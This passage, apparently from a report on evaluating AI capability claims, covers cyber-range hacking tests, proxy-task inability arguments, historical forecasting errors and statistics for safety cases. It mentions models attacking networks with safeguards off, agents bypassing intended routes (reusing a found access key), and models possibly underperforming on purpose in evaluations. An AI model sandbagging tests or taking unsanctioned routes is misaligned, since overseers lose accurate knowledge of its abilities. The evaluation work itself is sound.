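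In December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two later models solved a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 succeeded 12 times out of 12, with the fastest run taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave GPT-6.2 a head start.

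The table shows how much these small samples reveal about reliability, on the assumption that the attempts were independent.

| Test | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing an iPhone app, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 1 | 2.5 to 100% |
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74 to 100% |

Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability on Zero Energy, but they don't provide an interval for the success rate on other networks, because all twelve attempts were on that one. A company with staff watching for intruders would still be a different target.

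The AI Security Institute has also tried a real system. For two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy of the institute's own research platform, and they found and fixed several mistakes. This shows that the models are useful to defenders who know the system, but not what an outsider could have done with them.

### Arguing from failure

The opposite claim, that a system cannot do something harmful, needs a longer argument. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out its standard form. A red team lists the ways people or the system itself could cause the harm. For each one, the team designs a proxy task that the system would have to be able to do for the harm to happen that way. The team then fine-tunes the system on the proxy tasks and shows that it still fails them.

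Let H mean that the system can cause the harm, T₁ to Tₙ that it can carry out each listed threat, P₁ to Pₙ that it can do the matching proxy tasks, and F₁ to Fₙ that it failed them in testing. The argument then has three premises about the present:

H → T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ … ∨ Tₙ

Tᵢ → Pᵢ

Fᵢ → ¬Pᵢ

The argument assumes that the list of threats is complete, that each threat requires the ability to do its proxy task, and that the testers tried hard enough for failure to mean inability. If these premises hold and the system failed every proxy task, it cannot cause the harm. A fourth premise, that the system will remain unable for as long as people rely on the claim, extends the conclusion over time. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise.

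If the system passes a proxy task, the developer can no longer use that proxy to argue for inability, but the pass doesn't show that the system can do the real task. A model may have to know virology to help make a virus, but the laboratory trial showed how far good written answers can be from physical results.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses proxy tasks to assess hacking ability. One threat it covers is that a model could raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacking critical infrastructure. The tasks require finding hidden text in a target system, and the threshold is a human apprentice's score. Evaluators therefore need to know how people at each level perform without the model. Where the template breaks a claim into parts, it needs a further claim that no part is missing, and Goemans and colleagues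 assume some of these further claims without evidence.

### Is the list of threats complete?

Goemans and colleagues divide attacks into those that resemble known ones and those that don't. These two groups cover every attack, but testers have nothing to test in the second. Their template relies on watching for new kinds of attack after release and withdrawing the model if necessary. But harm might come faster than the developer can react, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

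For known attacks, the template focuses on the easiest ones, on the grounds that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This shortens the list of attacks, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for the model.

An evaluator could test completeness by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count fish. Two teams list threats without seeing each other's work. If they list n₁ and n₂ threats and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is

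N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

If two teams list 20 and 15 threats, and 12 threats appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25, of which the teams have found 23. If only 5 appear on both, the estimate is 60, and the teams have missed half. The true total is probably higher in both cases, because teams with similar training will overlook the same threats. Clymer and colleagues suggest giving the second team a stronger motive to find threats by asking outside experts to argue that the system is dangerous.

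### Is the proxy necessary?

The weakest premise is often that a system must be able to do the proxy task to do the real one. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) worry that a system acting on its own might succeed in "inhuman ways" that don't require competence at the proxy task. Clymer and colleagues, for example, suggest a test of whether a system could support itself on the internet and acquire power, which is to check whether it can open an account on a website for paid piecework. A system that failed this test might still earn money some other way.

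Tests on harmless tasks show that unexpected routes are common. When the agent in the App Store run lost its login details, it never completed the login but carried on with a stored access key it had found. A tester who had treated logging in as a necessary step would have wrongly predicted failure. On ExploitGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks through the intended flaw and on 226 when they counted other routes. Almost a third of its successes bypassed the intended flaw, as did 21 of 36 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. On Zero Energy, the models found routes that the testers had not placed there.

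People might have found some of these routes too, so the routes are evidence that test designers miss things, not that models think very differently from people. But any missed route makes this premise false, so the argument fails.

A change in conditions may also give a model another way to succeed. Suppose someone argues that the materials model can't discover a new solid because it is bad at choosing the next experiment, a skill chemists regard as essential. With a robotic laboratory and enough money, the model might find a good compound by making thousands of them almost at random. A fixed budget for experiments would rule that out, so the premise that this skill is essential may hold only for a claim that specifies the budget.

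Evaluators can use safe tasks that resemble the dangerous one to test the premise that any system able to do the task will also pass the proxy. They try many systems on both a safe task and the proxy, and look for any that do the task but fail the proxy. One such system refutes the premise for the safe task and casts doubt on it for the dangerous one. If they find none among thirty varied systems, the premise has some support, although the next system may work differently.

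The best proxy tests a step that every route to the dangerous ability has to include, as in Steel's comparison of metabolisms. Failure on an easier proxy is also stronger evidence that the system lacks the ability. A system that can't write a ten-line program is very unlikely to be able to write a complicated one, whereas a system that fails a hard, specialised exercise may not need that skill for the real task. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a task to show that the system is far from the dangerous ability, which they call a margin of safety. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers are left with hard proxies that are less clearly necessary for the real task.

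### Did the testers try hard enough?

Clymer and colleagues' main check is to fine-tune the model on examples of people doing the proxy task. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than failure with a prompt alone, but it is not conclusive. The training may go wrong, the examples may be too few, the model may be able to do the task by a method that the examples don't show, or it may underperform deliberately.

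How much effort testers need to put in depends on the attacker. Goemans and colleagues think that limited effort may be enough when the threat comes from amateurs. For a capable state, testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until further work brings little gain. Even then, the state may have private data on software flaws that the testers lack. Conservative thresholds can make up for part of this disadvantage.

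Testers can check whether more computing would still improve results by plotting success against the computing budget. In the institute's first tests, Mythos Preview was still improving at the maximum of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so its score there was not its upper limit. Testers should also find out where a run failed. Mythos Preview at first could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which concerned industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

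### How long will the result last?

In May, about a month after the published failure on Cooling Tower, ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved it in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's notes on the versions, Glasswing participants had received this better version on April 7, so the published failure described a weaker model than the one already in use. Chance may also have contributed to the failure, since even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%.

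A model can change after release through fine-tuning or a better scaffold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an argument that allows for a year of expected improvements in scaffolds and prompts and for a stated amount of extra training. Once either allowance runs out, the developer has to make a new case.

A claim about the models attackers can get next year must also cover models that have not been released yet. The AI Security Institute reports that in 2025, models anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the leaders on cyber tasks, and it has since found a narrower gap. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the gap at about four months, or seven months on The Last Ones. If the best commercial model fails an adequate test today, downloadable models will probably take at least several months to pass it,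 unless the gap closes sooner.

The margin has to grow with the pace of progress. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February had revised that to 4.7 months. The first rate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second 5.9-fold. An evaluator who set a one-year margin in November would have had to double it three months later. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

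## Cases in which capability was wrongly inferred

Companies have sold AI systems for work the systems could not do, and experts have said AI was years away from doing work that a system did within months. The people in the cases below generalized too far from real evidence. In several of these cases, a small test would have exposed the error.

### From a quiz show to cancer treatment

In February 2011, IBM's Watson beat two of the most successful champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. The clues were full of puns and covered almost every subject, so the win was an advance in finding answers in text. IBM and several hospitals inferred that the same technology could recommend cancer treatments by reading medical papers and patients' records.

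The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a cancer treatment advice system built on IBM's Watson, then shelved it without using it to treat patients. In 2018, the health news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described unsafe and incorrect recommendations from a related product, which doctors had trained on invented patient cases.

A quiz clue has one agreed answer, which somebody has usually written down, and a contestant who is unsure can stay silent. A cancer patient's record is long and often incomplete, specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and the published research may not cover the patient's case. Before selling anything, IBM could have measured the effect of these differences by having specialists compare Watson's recommendations with those of doctors for a few hundred real patients, without telling the specialists which were which.

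### An exam score and a search engine in place of a lawyer

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. Many people inferred that GPT-4 could do legal work better than most new lawyers. Eric Martínez re-estimated the percentile in 2024 and found that it was based on February sittings of the exam, when many candidates are retaking it after failing in July. The same score ranks much lower against other groups of test takers.

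| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates | About 90th percentile | Not given |
| First-time candidates | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

Anyone who had checked who else took the exam could have found this error. Even a correct percentile would not have supported the inference about legal work. A person who can write a good essay on contract law has usually spent years at law school, and can probably also read a client's file and notice that a page is missing. The exam works as a test of lawyers because these skills go together in people. Nobody had shown that they go together in a language model, and only testing the model on a sample of ordinary legal work could have shown it.

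Companies that sell legal-research tools made a different mistake when they treated the design of their tools as evidence that the answers would be accurate. They advertised the tools as free of hallucinations, meaning false or invented material, because the tools search a trusted database. Reynolds reports that a preregistered study by Magesh and colleagues (2025) later found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. Searching a database makes a model less likely to invent a case, but the search can still return the wrong case, and the model can misdescribe the right one.

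A lawyer who puts ten such queries to a tool with a 17% error rate has about an 84% chance of getting at least one bad answer, if the errors are independent:

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

A single hallucination is enough to refute a claim that there are none, and the companies would have needed little testing to find one. By the same arithmetic, if a lawyer had checked the answers to 25 queries like those in the study, the chance of finding at least one hallucination would have been about 99%, although 25 queries would have been too few to estimate the error rate.

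### Radiologists are still working

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. Networks had become much better at recognising objects in photographs, and Hinton inferred that within five years, or perhaps ten, they would read medical scans better than radiologists. Ten years later, radiologists are still in demand, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the specialty.

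Hinton's forecast about reading scans was closer to the truth than his advice about training radiologists. Networks now do well on many single tasks, such as spotting one disease on one type of scan. But a radiologist looks for hundreds of conditions, decides which scan a patient needs, discusses the results with other doctors and carries out some procedures. If reading scans takes 40% of a radiologist's time and a network halves that time, it saves 20% of the working day. If doctors then order more scans because they are cheaper, and the total work grows by a quarter, hospitals will need as many radiologists as before.

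A survey of how radiologists spend their time would have shown that an AI system's ability to read scans is weak evidence that it can replace radiologists. Testing at hospitals that had supplied no training images would also have helped, as it did for the COVID-19 networks.

### Limits that belonged to the method

Others have underestimated computers. Susskind (2026) writes in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence* that, until fairly recently, leading economists thought machines could not readily take over driving a car, diagnosing an illness or identifying a bird from a glimpse. Machines can now do all three. Susskind thinks the economists went wrong by assuming that a machine has to copy human reasoning to outperform people.

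The assumption was already doubtful in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. By Susskind's figures, Deep Blue calculated 330 million moves a second, while Kasparov could consider at most 110 on any one turn. But programmers had written Deep Blue's instructions, so economists could still believe that computers would struggle at tasks for which nobody could write instructions. Frey and Osborne took this view in their influential 2013 study of which jobs computers might take over. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that deep learning proved them wrong over the next decade. Neural networks learn from examples, and nobody has to understand the resulting calculations.

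Economists then drew a similar conclusion from the new method. Between 2012 and 2019, most successful systems learned to predict labels from labelled examples, and a popular book described AI as a way to make prediction cheap. Erdil reproduces a table of what AI could do in 2016, from a magazine article published that year by the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025.

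No test of 2013 computers would have shown what later networks could do. But Frey and Osborne could have asked whether the limit came from the task or from the way people then built software. Falling error rates on ImageNet were early evidence that it came from the software, because programs were getting better at recognising dogs, another task for which nobody could write down rules.

Erdil thinks the same mistake affects a well-known forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu, published in 2024, that AI will raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil roughly reconstructs the calculation. Language models can affect about 20% of work, automation would pay for itself in 23% of that, and it would cut costs there by about 15%:

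0.20 × 0.23 × (1/0.85 − 1) ≈ 0.8%

The 20% figure is other researchers' estimate of what language models could plausibly do at the time. If later systems can do work that the models of 2024 could not do at all, the figure is too low, even if Acemoglu measured everything else carefully. The ten-year forecast period is not over, so the forecast can't yet be counted as an error.

Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide for tasks that systems can already do to some extent. For tasks at which they fail completely, he starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computing is enough. Developers already have that much, so they lack a good enough algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take between 10³⁰ operations, a high estimate of what developers had already used, and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit on what evolution could have used. He treats each factor of ten in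 that range as equally likely. If developers' total grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the fifteen factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance should be significantly higher than 10% because developers have options that evolution lacked. The equal likelihoods only express ignorance, so the number deserves little trust, but the method doesn't treat failure today as evidence that a task is out of reach.

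Erdil predicted that a need for scientific skills would make a job easier for language models to automate, because evolution has made people very efficient at seeing and moving but not at scientific reasoning. Other researchers had expected it to make a job harder to automate.

### Mathematics in 2026

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Willison (2025) quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, who answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon. Litt explained that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years, and that AI systems seemed to have trouble with long-term planning and consistency. He allowed that some of these obstacles might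 soon disappear.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function that determines how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The hypothesis is that all the important points where the function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On November 20, 2026, sixteen months after Litt's comment, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof produced with the company's internal models.

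djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That is more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which some people thought were AI's main strength, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

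Past rates would have been a very bad guide to those six months. In AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, researchers found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years. The chance that a given conjecture falls within T years is then

1 − 2^(−T/100)

For half a year the formula gives about 0.35%, so mathematicians should have resolved about a third of a problem out of 100. The actual number was roughly ninety times as high. For the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, the formula gives 21 out of 100, which is consistent with djbinder's comparison, although the two lists of problems differ. The rate was therefore a reasonable guide while people did the work.

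Forecasters who took AI into account were also too cautious. In March 2025, Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to human experts'. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as saying the odds were 3 to 1, so the bet made sense only if he thought his chance of losing was below 25%. By February 2026 he expected to lose, and Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* reported in August that he had conceded.

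Other forecasts concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, famous math problems that include the Riemann hypothesis. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* adds forecasts by Dan Mayland, who has an excellent record on other questions. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, had only 17 forecasters.

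| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | AI solves a Millennium problem or gives substantial help | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland | The same | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Metaculus | An AI system solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 |

The exact terms of the questions justify some of this caution. The panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognizes the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland chose 2% for 2027 because of that rule, so the figure is almost no evidence of what AI could do. On Metaculus, the proof might not count because Alpöge contributed to it. But the rules don't explain all of the caution, since Litt's bet had no such delay. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and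 Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, also quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

By then they had strong evidence to the contrary. On October 6, OpenAI had published a proof that ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might still have been. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that such a result had seemed "complete science fiction". Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dinner on the evening before Alpöge's announcement. Someone there asked whether an AI proof was still several years away. Aaronson cited the October result and answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

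Some of the evidence was available even earlier. Litt admitted in February to misjudging the models that already existed, as well as future ones. A forecaster in 2025 could have tested the existing models on a few dozen open problems to see how far they got.

### What a checked proof settles

Alpöge's claim had no precedent, and the proof ran to 17 million lines of code, far more than anyone could read. People still accepted it within a day because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why they had full confidence in the proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved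 was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

None of these checks depends on who or what found the proof, so the models needed no track record. Few other domains have such checks. A second laboratory could confirm a new material, but that takes longer. Nobody can check a treatment recommendation for a single patient this way, because the patient receives only one treatment.

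The proof also avoids the common problem that a company can choose which impressive results to publish. Yudkowsky notes that people could reasonably suspect AI of solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but they had named the Riemann hypothesis as a milestone long in advance.

A proof, like any single success, does not show how likely a system is to solve the next problem. When OpenAI announced ten mathematical results in the summer of 2026, each costing less than $2,000, Willison (2026) remarked that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

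The October release did include the number of problems posed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9.3%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 5.9% of the problems posed. Of the 372, 42% had complete Lean certificates, or about 3.9% of the problems posed. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems people choose and what they count as success. If the model behind the ten summer results had succeeded on 9.3% of its attempts, at $2,000 per attempt, each success would have cost about $21,500.

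Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. He may be right, but anyone who concludes from the proof that AI can now do all kinds of difficult work, including work that nobody can check, is making the same mistake as those who inferred from Watson's quiz show win that it could help treat cancer.

### How people generalise from one answer

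Historical cases show that people make such errors but not how they form the beliefs behind them. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports a controlled survey on this question. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how the model had answered a different question, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks.

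For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed predictable patterns. BERT, a small language model fine-tuned on the survey, achieved an AUROC of 0.81 in predicting whether an estimate would change, compared with 0.60 for a method based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would change their estimate more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

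People's habits of generalizing from one answer to another suit human experts better than language models. Llama 2 70B, for example, correctly worked out an economic quantity but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also kept track of two football players who swapped positions but got a nearly identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made people more confident that the model would get the second question right.

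Vafa and colleagues prove that a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in use, because people choose what to use it for. Let h(x | f) be the share of use that people give to question x after trying model f, and let t be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The success rate in use is then

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, the first scores 33% and the second 67%. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and its answers will always be right. The same user may infer from the second model's success at multivariable calculus that it can do all mathematics. If they ask it the three kinds of question equally often, a third of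 its answers will be wrong. The second model still gives more correct answers in total, so which model is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well their results matched people's expectations, which they estimated using BERT. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When users would rely on a model only if they were at least 99% sure it would answer correctly, GPT-4 came last, at 0.379, behind the much weaker Alpaca, at 0.392. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

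The evidence for that last comparison is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to people's average doubt on the questions a model gets wrong. People would therefore have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, and Alpaca about 61%. With only 500 sampled pairs of questions per model, chance could explain that difference. The better supported finding is that people expected too much of every model on the questions it got wrong. People also saw only one answer each time, whereas regular users may learn a model's weak points. They don't always learn them, though. The developers in METR's first trial used AI throughout and still believed that it had saved them time.

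### What the errors have in common

In both the bar exam and the survey, people made the mistake of applying expectations formed on humans to a machine. People who have a hard skill usually have the easier ones too, so an examiner can test the hard skill and assume the rest. With a language model, an evaluator has to test the easier skills as well.

With Watson, the legal tools and radiology, people wrongly inferred that a system could do a whole job from evidence that it could do one part. Finding an answer in text is only part of choosing a treatment, searching a database is only part of legal research, and reading scans is only part of radiology. Listing each job's steps beside the evidence for each would have made the missing evidence obvious. The materials developer's list would have good evidence beside "write simulation code" and none beside "decide when to abandon a compound".

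The economists and many mathematicians assumed a current limit would last. Evaluators can guard against this mistake by stating the system and date in every negative claim. "AI can't do original research" may be false by the time anyone reads it, but "Claude Opus 4.8 failed at this in June with a budget of $3,000" stays true even if later models succeed.

Guarding against overestimating AI systems can lead people to underestimate them, and vice versa. Someone may dismiss a real advance because they remember Watson, or believe the next sales pitch because they remember the Riemann hypothesis, but neither memory is evidence about a new system.

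### Why these cases give no error rate

These cases are famous because somebody was badly wrong, so they don't show how often capability claims are wrong. A writer could easily find half a dozen striking errors whether 5% or 50% of all claims were wrong. The cases also can't show whether people overstate capability more often than they understate it, because a writer can choose the number of each to suit the argument.

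The historical record is skewed even before anyone selects cases from it, because undated claims can be settled in only one direction. One success can disprove an undated negative claim, but no number of failures can prove it. An undated positive claim, such as "AI will one day replace radiologists", can be proved but never disproved. Hinton's forecast could fail because it included a date.

To get a fair sample, researchers would list claims before the results were known, using a selection rule that did not depend on how the claims might turn out. The list could include every claim about an untested task in five developers' release notes from one year, along with the negative claims in a fixed set of journals. Each claim would need a named system, a standard of success and a date. People with no stake in the answers would then judge every claim, including unremarkable ones that turned out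 to be right, and report how many they could not settle.

The sample would also have to be fairly large. If 30 out of 100 claims proved wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate would run from about 21% to 40%, assuming the claims were independent, and many would not be. For example, a few closely related systems solved the 32 mathematical problems within six months, so a forecaster who had expected all of them to stay open made closer to one mistake than 32.

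The expert panel has some of these features, since it gathers precise forecasts every month from a chosen group. But its organisers pick the questions, and most are about the state of the world in a given year. A developer who wants to know how often claims like "this model can run a three-month project" come true would need to keep a separate list of such claims and wait for people to try the projects.

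## Putting a number on a claim without a track record

A developer that records its claims may wait years to learn how often they turn out to be true. Until then, customers and regulators have to decide how much to believe each claim, and many will want a probability. Test results alone can provide a basis for one only if there are enough of them and the new cases resemble the tested ones.

### What a clean run of tests can show

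Suppose a system gets through n test cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, and the cases are a random sample of those it will meet in use, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 200 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and halving that bound would take 200 more. The same bound applies to claims of inability. If a system fails all 200 attempts at a task, its success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, and at that rate 200 more attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

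Twenty trials are enough for a rough check on whether a system succeeds half the time, but showing that failures are very rare takes far more. Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles this would take for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles without a death by then, a record compatible with a death rate about 200 times that of human drivers.

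Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft, where regulators may want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They show that if a tester starts with no opinion and sees t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The tester can therefore give only even odds that the program will run for as long as it already has without failing. Even odds on a billion hours would require a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Initial confidence in the program helps only if it is already about as strong as the desired conclusion. Each repair may introduce a new fault, so the tester then needs another long run without failure. AI developers who update a model every few weeks have the same problem.

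### When the new cases may be different

These calculations all assume that future cases resemble the tested ones. Strigini, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defends the mileage argument and notes that it assumes no change in the car or in how people use it. In an untested domain, this is the assumption most in doubt.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a way to include the doubt in the calculation. Let A be the assumption that the new cases are like the old. An evaluator estimates the probability of A separately and, to be cautious, supposes that the system always fails if A is false:

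P(failure) ≤ P(failure | A) × P(A) + 1 − P(A)

If the failure rate on familiar cases is 1.5% and there is an 80% chance that the new cases are similar, the worst-case failure rate on the new cases is 21.2%. This assumes that the system always fails if the new cases are not similar. If the developer then runs 2,000 trials on familiar cases without a failure, the 1.5% drops to 0.15%, but the worst-case rate drops only to 20.1%. To reduce it much further, the developer needs evidence about how the new cases differ from the familiar ones.

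### Starting from a prior

With no trials at all, the upper bound on the failure rate is 100%. An evaluator who wants something more useful needs a prior, which is a probability held before seeing any results. The best-known rule for setting one comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a system has succeeded s times in n trials, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

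Laplace's rule of succession follows from treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a materials project that nobody has tried, it gives a 50% chance of success.

That 50% depends on what the evaluator claims to be ignorant about. Suppose a project succeeds only if the model gets through each of three months, with the same chance q each time. If every value of q is equally likely, the average of q³ is 1/4, so the project has a 25% chance of success. If the evaluator divides the project into 13 weeks instead, the chance is 1/14, or about 7%. An evaluator who knows nothing about the project could therefore arrive at 50%, 25% or 7%.

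The estimate also depends on which earlier cases count as similar. The table applies Laplace's rule to results from earlier sections.

| Class of earlier cases | Record | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month materials projects | None | 50% |
| Research papers by agents in the shadow evaluations | 0 of 2 acceptable | 25% |
| Open mathematical problems that OpenAI posed | Results on 372 of about 4,000 | 9% |
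| Completed attempts by GPT-6.2 on the Zero Energy network | 12 of 12 | 93% |

The last three classes all consist of hard tasks for an AI system, and someone could argue for any of them as the best comparison with the materials project. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among such classes the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have a version of it, including the one that treats probability as a personal degree of belief, though people often think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency.

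If no single prior is defensible, an evaluator can use several and report the range of answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* supports this with the example of forecasting global temperature in 2080. Someone who gives a probability of 0.75 would struggle to explain why it isn't 0.75001. One way to get a range is to add two imaginary trials to the record and let them be anything from two failures to two successes. After s successes in n real trials, the estimated chance of success next time then runs from s/(n + 2) to (s + 2)/(n + 2). The range is 0 to 50% for the shadow evaluations and 86 to 100% for Zero Energy. For the untried materials project it is 0 to 100%, because there are no real trials to narrow it.

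*Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* discusses an objection by the philosophers Roger White and Aron Vallinder that evidence can fail to shift the ranges people use. If the range includes a prior worth a million imaginary failures, a dozen real successes will hardly move its lower end. Limiting each prior to the weight of two imaginary trials avoids this, but someone has to choose the limit. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that the problem doesn't arise for a large class of such ranges. An evaluator can exclude priors that no feasible amount of evidence would change, and report doing so.

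### Chains of premises

Evaluators often have to estimate confidence in an argument with several premises, such as an inability argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect any new kind of AI-enabled attack and withdraw its model within seven days. The developer would have to detect the attack, revise the safety case and take the model offline. For each of these three steps, the evaluator needs confidence in the evidence and in the assumption that makes the evidence relevant, which gives six components. The seventh is that the steps follow one another without delay.

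If the seven components are independent and the claim needs all of them, the evaluator multiplies their probabilities. With 95% confidence in each,

0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70

For 95% confidence in the claim, each of its seven components needs a confidence of 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this level for components that involve forecasts, such as whether executives would switch off a profitable model. The whole safety case has many more components than this part.

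Components are rarely independent. The same team and budget may support all three steps, so a funding cut could undermine them together. A more cautious rule is to add up the doubts. Seven doubts of 5% make 35%, so confidence is at least 65%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of this rule, but the bound holds however the doubts are related. If the seven components always hold or fail together, confidence is 95%. An evaluator who knows only that each component is 95% likely should therefore report a range from 65% to 95%.

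These rules also penalise thoroughness, because a developer who identifies seven components will report less confidence than one who overlooks four of them. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed such calculations negatively and one positively.

The calculations are more useful for deciding what to investigate. In an example with made-up probabilities, Barrett and colleagues start with 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. Answering a doubt about whether monitoring would catch an attack raises that to 25%, but answering a doubt about whether staff would follow the shutdown procedure raises it only to 20%. Other things being equal, the developer should investigate the monitoring first.

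### Independent lines of evidence

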